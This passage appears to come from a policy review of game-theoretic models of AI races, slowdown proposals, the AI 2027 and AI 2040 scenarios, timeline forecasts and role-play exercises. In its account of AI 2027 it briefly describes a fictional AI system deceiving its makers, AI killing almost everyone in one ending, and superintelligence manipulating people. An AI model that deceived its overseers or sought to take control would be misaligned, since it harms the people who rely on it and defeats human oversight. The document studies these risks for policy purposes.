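The two games call for different policies. In a Stag Hunt, inspections may be enough to sustain an agreement, because a developer that is sure its rival will hold back wants to hold back too. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer with the same assurance could win by racing ahead, so an agreement also needs penalties or rewards.

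*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites suggestive evidence about which game the companies are playing. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Taken literally, Hassabis was describing a Stag Hunt, but a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could give the same answer, hoping its rivals would slow down first.

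*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, derives the type of game from views about risk. Suppose a mutual pause has a value of 0, winning has a value of *W*, a catastrophe has a value of −*D*, and a powerful AI causes the catastrophe with probability *q*. Building the AI while the rival pauses is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is worse than pausing, and the game is a Stag Hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad.

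How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, because the comparison assumes that the rival has paused. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn this Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. It can still make co-operation fragile, because the worse losing is, the more confident a player must be that its rival will pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe −9, and *q* is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a player should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is worth −5, the figure is 71 percent.

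### Five factors that favour co-operation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield organised their proposals around these payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make companies more likely to co-operate on safety. One is high trust, which means a higher *p*. Each of the other four changes one payoff. In the Stag Hunt above, a change of one point in any of them lowers the required trust from two thirds to a half:

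| Factor | Payoff that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual co-operation is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Co-operating alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Defecting on a co-operator gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | 2 becomes 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only two of the five factors can make mutual co-operation stable. Either the payoff for mutual co-operation (4) has to rise above the payoff for racing while the other side co-operates (5), or the payoff for racing has to fall below 4. Greater trust or greater fear of mutual racing cannot make co-operation stable.

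Askell and her co-authors proposed that companies and others correct mistaken beliefs, for example that safety risks are negligible or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They also proposed joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight of AI development, and incentives to meet high safety standards. Joint research can increase the shared benefits, oversight can increase trust, and penalties for unsafe work can reduce the advantage of defecting. Correcting beliefs takes the fewest resources of these, but it works only if the beliefs are wrong. If a company correctly expects to profit from racing, a regulator or a large customer usually has to change its payoff.

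### When safety rules help and when they harm

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues asked whether regulation would always help. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have earned more instead of calculating an equilibrium. Successful strategies therefore spread through a population.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a certain number of rounds of work to dominate a market. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that destroys their gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes how each round's market income depends on speed and on whether unsafe conduct is detected. A safe developer facing an unsafe one that moves 1.5 times as fast gets 40 percent of that income, or all of it if the unsafe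 conduct is detected.

A simplified version shows why regulation can help or harm. Suppose the final prize is so large that everything else is negligible, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers have equal chances of winning the prize, and each one's chance is worth 1 per unit of time. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each one's chance is worth 1.5 if they avoid a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize, worth 3, and the safe one gets nothing.

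Let *k* be the chance of a setback. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > 1.5(1 − *k*), so *k* must be above 33 percent. But in a population with equal numbers of each type, safe developers earn 0.5 on average and unsafe ones earn 2.25(1 − *k*). Safe conduct spreads from this even split only if *k* is above 78 percent.

Regulation therefore helps when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, because in that range developers would be better off if they were all safe, yet unsafe conduct spreads. Above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, unsafe developers gain more from their speed than they lose in setbacks, and compulsory safety leaves them worse off.

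In their overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), Han and colleagues report that punishing all unsafe conduct reduces it where regulation is needed but holds back useful innovation where risk is low. They got better results by punishing only developers that had voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke the promise. A real developer that planned to race might refuse to promise, so this policy would need to reward promising, for example with access to government contracts.

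The warning about over-regulation also depends on who suffers the setback. In the 2019 model, the unsafe developer bears the risk, but when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, much of the loss falls on someone with no share in the prize. Suppose that each setback in the simplified version also causes outsiders harm worth 3. The value of *k* above which safe development is better for society then falls from 33 percent to 11 percent, and the range in which safety rules do harm shrinks by two thirds.

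In the laboratory experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and its maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the simplified version of the model, unsafe conduct should spread at 60 percent and safe conduct at 90, but participants' behaviour did not differ significantly between those two levels. The comparison is rough because the experiment also paid participants in every round and based their risk on how often they had chosen to be unsafe. Participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, while their measured attitudes to risk predicted little. If companies behave similarly, increasing the penalty for an accident may do less than reassuring them that they can come second without serious harm to their business.

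### Whether companies could slow down together

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of capabilities until safety research caught up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether two companies that cared only about profit would do this without government involvement.

In their model, each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. If the leading company gets ahead of safety, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, more slowly, as its rival's capability grows.

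In an illustrative case, safety advances at a speed of 0.5, each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains 0.5 units of extra capability per unit of time, and its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Both do better by slowing down together if the disaster rate is above 0.5. But a company that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, so it has reason to slow down alone only if the disaster rate is above 1.

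Below 0.5, the companies race. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. If safety research advances at a speed of 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, in addition to reducing the danger directly.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose companies see a rival's progress only when it releases a model, six months after building it. A company that breaks a pacing agreement can then race for six months before anyone responds. If safety advances at half speed, that company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, an agreement lasts only if rivals can detect cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and report on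 unreleased models.

Transparency does not always help, even when companies can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart. Fast detection lets each company wait to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, somewhat better detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though very fast detection restores it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they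 may as well try to win. Below that number, giving each firm more computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe, because some of it goes to safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the benefit of a common rule. In the model, three laboratories start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the others slow somewhat, and the chance falls only to 57 percent. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model was also unilateral, but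 a far milder form of restraint.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose a strength of competition that makes racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research, so the model is not evidence that competition would have this effect. The common rule leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for that research, which is close to a ban. If the rule is allowed to delay progress by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

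### Deterrence and verified agreements between states

States have options that companies lack, including sabotage and treaties. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, modelled a race between two countries for policymakers in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI gets a larger benefit, but acceleration makes AGI riskier. If the advantage of being first outweighs the extra risk, both accelerate. If the extra risk outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but co-operation becomes more stable.

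*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models an AI race in which the United States and China can choose sabotage. Mutual co-operation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage in the basic game. Co-operation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

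Other writers regard the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal for mutually assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

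*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to an AGI race. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *I* the cost of striking and *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. A strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *π* = 0.5 and *I* = 1, that threshold rises from 102 to 202 as the damage rises from 100 to 200, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives a stronger reason to wait. In the paper's AGI race, a player cannot reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when to deploy. Sabotage might restore some deterrence by making an attempt to win less likely to succeed.

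A treaty has to deal with the same temptation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements by how much a state would improve its chance of winning by being the first to break one. Under an agreement that only monitors chips, a state could suddenly switch all its chips to a secret project. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), connects what it takes to deter cheating to how long the other side has to respond. It treats deterrence as temporary because growing computing power changes what a cheater can achieve in that time.

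### How far the assumptions decide the answer

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reach opposite conclusions about whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe encourages restraint, because they make different assumptions about the rival. The first assumes that waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe, while the second assumes that both sides can pause and that no catastrophe occurs if they do. Mathematics cannot settle whether China or the United States would in fact pause.

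Other models assume their conclusions more directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each state's payoff as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for catastrophe, so any state that slows down alone is worse off by assumption. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so their model can show when countries should develop it more carefully, but not whether they should agree to forgo it.

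Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), say that only the ranking of their payoffs matters, not the particular numbers. A ranking is enough to distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt, but not to determine how much trust a Stag Hunt requires. Changing the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 1 keeps the ranking the same, but lowers how probable the other side's cooperation must be from two thirds to a half.

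Abraham and colleagues present their model as a neutral framework that helps policymakers separate the dangers of the technology from those of competition. The model makes disagreements easier to locate, but it is not neutral about whether AGI gets built. Gan replies by varying the inputs. Competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe in a race is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. In every version of the comparison Gan reports, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all laboratories. That consistency is a better reason to believe the finding than any single figure.

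Researchers could measure some of the missing payoffs, at least roughly, by privately asking officials and executives to rank the four outcomes. They could also ask them to estimate how likely their rivals are to hold back. Respondents might answer strategically, but their rankings would still be better evidence than the modeller's guess.

Calling the situation a race may also help to cause one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned that the rhetoric could undermine co-operation. In a Stag Hunt, an official who thinks a rival is 70 percent likely to co-operate would hold back, but one who reads daily about the rival's race for supremacy might lower the estimate to 60 percent and choose to race. The rival would then have good reason to do the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the rhetoric would make no difference, because both sides would race anyway,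 so telling officials that they are in one does most harm when it is false.

### Influence on policy

The influence of these models on decisions is harder to trace than their influence on other models, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a government changing course because of one. The closest example at a company may be OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This resembles the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended, but the charter cites no model. Brundage was working at OpenAI when he helped write the paper on the five factors, so the ideas could at least have reached one developer.

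In 2026, events influenced the models more than the reverse. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's proposal. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan then applied the racing model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow development, because it neither limits any company's speed nor reduces what each stands to gain from going faster.

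## AI 2027, AI 2040 and role-play exercises

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes the names, dates and personalities that game-theoretic models of an AI race leave out. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, combined a month-by-month story with numerical forecasts and role-play exercises. In July 2026 the group used a similar combination in *AI 2040*, this time to recommend a policy.

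### How the authors wrote AI 2027

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027, uses the resulting AI to speed up its own research and has superintelligence by the end of the year. China steals one of its models and stays close behind. In October the public learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's newest system is probably deceiving its makers, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

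Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants.

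Writing a single path month by month makes it hard to be vague. A scenario matrix can include "governments respond" without further detail, but a story like this has to specify which government responded, what it knew by then and what it did. However, the two endings share nearly all their assumptions up to October 2027, so a policy that works in both has still not been tested against slow progress, as it would be in at least two of the five British scenarios.

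People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that anticipated much of the rise of chatbots, and Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* calls that earlier scenario "shockingly accurate". This was a real success, but many people write about the future of AI, and readers mostly remember the ones who turn out to be right.

### The timeline model

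The rest of the story depends on when OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods to estimate when one will arrive.

The first method extends METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. Its main inputs are the current horizon, the time it takes to double, whether the doublings speed up, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and then adds time for the abilities such an AI would still lack, such as working in very large code bases. Each input was a range, and a computer drew values from the ranges many times. The spread of resulting dates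 was the forecast.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied their own inputs. So did three forecasters at the company FutureSearch, which published its results in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. The second method gave:

| Forecaster | Median year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |

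These intervals are very wide. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland's median was 2030, three years later than the date in the scenario he helped write. FutureSearch's median was later still, partly because it thought dividing a project among many AI agents and combining the results would be hard.

The most criticized assumption was that progress might be faster than exponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking about a tenth less time than the last. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. That requires just over 14 doublings, which take 71 months at a steady rate but 39 if each is a tenth shorter than the last.

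If the horizon today is only one minute, the steady trend needs almost 30 more months to reach the same point, while the accelerating one needs only five more. The accelerating trend fits any number of doublings into 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), after which the horizon is infinite. Under this assumption, evidence about what AI can do today hardly affects the date. The forecasters made the assumption because an AI that can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, so at some point longer tasks should stop being harder. That may be right, but the few measurements available in early 2025 could not show whether the doublings were already speeding up, and a lot of the forecast depended on whether they were.

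To fit a curve to past RE-Bench scores, the authors had to guess the maximum possible score, and their date for reaching it was hard to reconcile with their own time-horizon trend. They accepted that leaving RE-Bench out might be reasonable. *Comments on AI 2027* objected more generally that forecasters who list the gaps between a benchmark and real work keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, though it conceded that people had once said similar things about chess.

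The authors also had to apologise for posting a graph on social media that did not show a typical run of their model. They corrected several points, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and added an analysis of how much that assumption mattered. Lifland's forecast moved somewhat later.

### Revisions in both directions

At the end of 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which also represents AI speeding up AI research. The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

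In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was late 2029, but by April it was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to a shorter measured doubling time, four months instead of five and a half. Another reason it gives is that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This cut is a personal judgement, and it reduces the number of doublings required by more than one and a half.

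Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred a new anchor, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They extrapolated uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. If AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, it will make them twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months.

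Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 percent. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

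They checked the date in several ways and got answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. But the METR report influenced them most, and METR had said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, and the August model might have needed little correction. The forecast could move back, because it moved this far on one uncertain estimate from one company.

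The forecasters also listed possible reasons why their model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. An outside variant of the model shows how much a single assumption can change the forecast date. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will still work at scale, and knowing whether a better score means a better model. If AI improves equally fast at both, the variant predicts AI that can replace top experts in nearly every field in June 2027. If AI improves at the second only a sixth as fast, which is plausible because that skill is hard to test, the predicted date is February 2029.

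The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions stress-test influential models like this one, as they do in climate science. It also recommends that officials use such forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than plan around a forecast date. The AI Futures Project makes outside testing fairly easy because it publishes its model and invites corrections.

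### The predictions against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in February 2026 and estimated that the forecast quantities were changing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
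| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027 also predicted 2025 well. In its story, AI agents could order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet but struggled to find users, while specialised coding agents changed how programmers worked.

The 65 percent figure depends on how one averages. It comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Over individual predictions the mean was 75 percent and the median 84, though the authors trust these figures less. The choice matters because they used the result to redate the story's takeoff, the run from automated coding to superintelligence that fills 2027. From April 2025, that year begins after 21 months and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.84 gives May 2027 to July 2028.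 (After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors themselves arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.)

The faulty graph also made the forecast harder to judge. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Readers who remembered the graph would have concluded that the forecast had failed, when running the code would have suggested that it was on track.

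If METR's estimates are right, by November 2026 AI was speeding up AI research as much as AI 2027 had predicted for April 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged this speedup to be behind the scenario's schedule. The two assessments probably differ partly because progress accelerated sharply during the year and partly because one of the measurements is poor.

Some of the politics went differently than in AI 2027. The story follows one dominant American company, but in late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The story also has no serious attempt at a slowdown before the leak of October 2027. However, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking for tools to pace AI development, and Anthropic delayed a training run that November.

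### AI 2040 as a recommendation

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. AI research becomes public, so each side can see what the other is doing and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Mutual threats to destroy computing power, modelled on nuclear deterrence, help keep the deal in place. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the scenario as a call to slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, since people cannot prevent it altogether.

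*AI 2040* describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" and does not expect governments to adopt it. It predicts what would follow if they did, which makes it a long conditional forecast in the form of a story. Its main claims can't be tested unless a government signs the deal, whereas events could count against *AI 2027* as early as the summer of 2025.

The British government's scenarios leave out new policy so that departments can add their own, whereas *AI 2040* is built around one policy. *AI 2040* calls this technique "scenario scrutiny" and holds that most proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. A licensing law may sound sensible until the writer has to say who inspects a data centre in another country and what happens when the inspector finds something. Supplements to *AI 2040* address such problems,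 including secret AI projects and the gradual decay of the deal.

This is a useful discipline, but a plan's supporters are the wrong people to do all of it. They look for a path on which the plan works, and a skilled writer can usually find one. A government would learn more from an opponent who started from the same deal and wrote the most plausible story of its collapse. AI 2040 does compare Plan A with four alternatives, which at least makes readers consider what else a government might do.

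In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before any serious domestic regulation. Within a month, after the employees' letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and work towards an international deal, partly because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to copy. They said they had spent less than a week on these proposals.

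### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, before post-training turns it into a useful assistant or agent. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

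The main reason for this surprising figure is that Anthropic's researchers kept working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would make them 6 percent more productive. If they have to use the old one for 42 more days, they lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. If the new model would make them 25 percent more productive, they lose ten and a half days. They would lose the full 42 days only if they could do nothing useful without the new model.

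Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a related idea from OpenAI, a common limit on how good pretrained models are allowed to become, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and explain two further assumptions. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect researchers to keep discovering better methods during a pause and to apply them all at once when it ends, so that capabilities catch up quickly.

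The first of these is the easiest to dispute. The OpenAI graph that prompted their analysis shows pretraining itself improving remarkably fast over the past year or so. If that improvement is driving much of the recent progress, six weeks without a new pretrained model should delay progress by more than a few days. Lifland himself thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The group's estimates for other measures are much larger:

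| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait before AI research can use each new model | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
| The same with a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15 percent cap on the share of computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

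Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one for legislation. A waiting period slows progress more than a single delay because it applies to every new model, and each delayed model is then later in helping to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that companies would still keep working with their best earlier model, which is only slightly worse. They ran the group's forecasting model themselves and got a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Their results are close to Lifland's, which is a check on the arithmetic but not on the assumptions. The cap comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, who call their figure rough. It causes the longest delay because it limits compute, which research needs every day.

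Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering how far it set Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Both can be right, and a pause that sets one company back a lot but delays dangerous AI by three days is a good argument for rules that bind every company. The delay also had a purpose that Lifland's estimate doesn't cover. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the benefit has little to do with when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

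The numbers reflect a disagreement about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. A few extra weeks at the right moment would therefore be valuable if Amodei is right, but would make almost no difference if Lifland is.

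The estimate came out after the announcement, so it cannot have influenced the decision to delay. The group had a better chance of influencing the waiting period, having suggested limits of this kind in August. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), published on 24 November, responded to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had argued for blocking the internal use of new models. Hubinger had therefore reached a similar idea, with or without the group's help. The model contributed a shared unit, days of delay, for comparing proposals that otherwise have little in common.

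### Intelligence Rising

The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* are part of a wider practice of using role-play to explore AI's future. Shahar Avin, who chaired the 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI with Brundage, surveyed the ways of exploring that future, from novels to opinion polls. He concluded that participatory methods such as role-play were perhaps the most promising, provided they were realistic and used data. That work led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game that he and his colleagues began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gave firmer rules in 2019.

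Players form teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All the teams are trying to develop radically transformative AI. In each turn they negotiate, adopt policies openly or in secret, and decide which research to fund. Facilitators work out the consequences and describe the new state of the world, and the next turn begins from there. Unlike the agents in Brundage and Kristoffersson's simulation, the players can bluff, take offence or come up with ideas the designers didn't anticipate.

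Avin and other facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between teams were common and made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal models instead of building them. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required co-operation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

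These observations are sensible, but the 43 games are not independent pieces of evidence. The same small group wrote the rules, ran the games and interpreted the results, partly from memory. If the rules make theft easy, it will recur in game after game, however good real companies' security is. The finding about co-operation may likewise reflect what the designers believed when they decided which actions lead to disaster. Players also know that it's a game. Someone acting as president for an afternoon has no voters or generals to answer to and may take a risk just to see what happens.

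The designers could separate some of these effects by randomly assigning groups to two versions of the game, one where theft is easy and one where it is hard. If agreements collapsed equally often in both versions, theft would probably not be the reason. The designers could also ask players beforehand what they expected the other side to do. Role-play is likely to be most useful for finding moves that nobody had considered and for giving officials practice, as military exercises do. It can show that a sequence of events is possible, but how often it happens in the game is a poor guide to its probability.

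The same caution applies to *AI 2027*. The story may present a president's hesitation as what happens because an exercise persuaded its authors that a president would hesitate at that point.

### Whether a vivid story misleads

Tetlock's experts probably overestimated the chance of futures for Canada that they had imagined in detail, and readers of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step convincing may well think the ending is likely. The title of *AI 2027* made this worse by naming a year earlier than Lifland's own median forecast, which was in a supplement that far fewer people read than the story.

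Avin's survey warns that popular fiction can anchor people to extreme futures and crowd out more nuanced ones, and that novelists are seldom held to account for misleading readers. *AI 2027* is more accountable than a typical novel because its authors graded it publicly, but it is more open to the criticism about anchoring. Inference Magazine recommended it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert the reader, and reading it as fiction does not encourage people to check the confidence intervals.

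Vividness can also make a forecast easier to dismiss. A reader who finds one step absurd may reject the whole argument, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on that step. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes debates over whether people would notice a superintelligence manipulating them. The project replied that its overall forecast would be the same if AI turned out to be bad at manipulation.

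Nobody seems to have run an experiment on readers of *AI 2027*, so the strength of these effects is unknown. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving some people the story, some the numerical forecasts and some both, then asking all of them when they expect a superhuman coder. If those who had read only the story gave much earlier dates than those who had seen the forecasts, that would be a good reason to print the probabilities in the story's margin.

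### Whether a forecast changes what it predicts

Talk of a race may help cause one, but a forecast of disaster may frighten people into preventing it. There is some evidence about who read *AI 2027*, but much less about what they did as a result.

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat raised the possibility of a pause, Vance asked whether China would pause too. That is the right question in a Stag Hunt, where each side should cooperate only if it expects the other to. His response also suggests that a reader can accept the scenario's account of the race without accepting its argument for slowing down.

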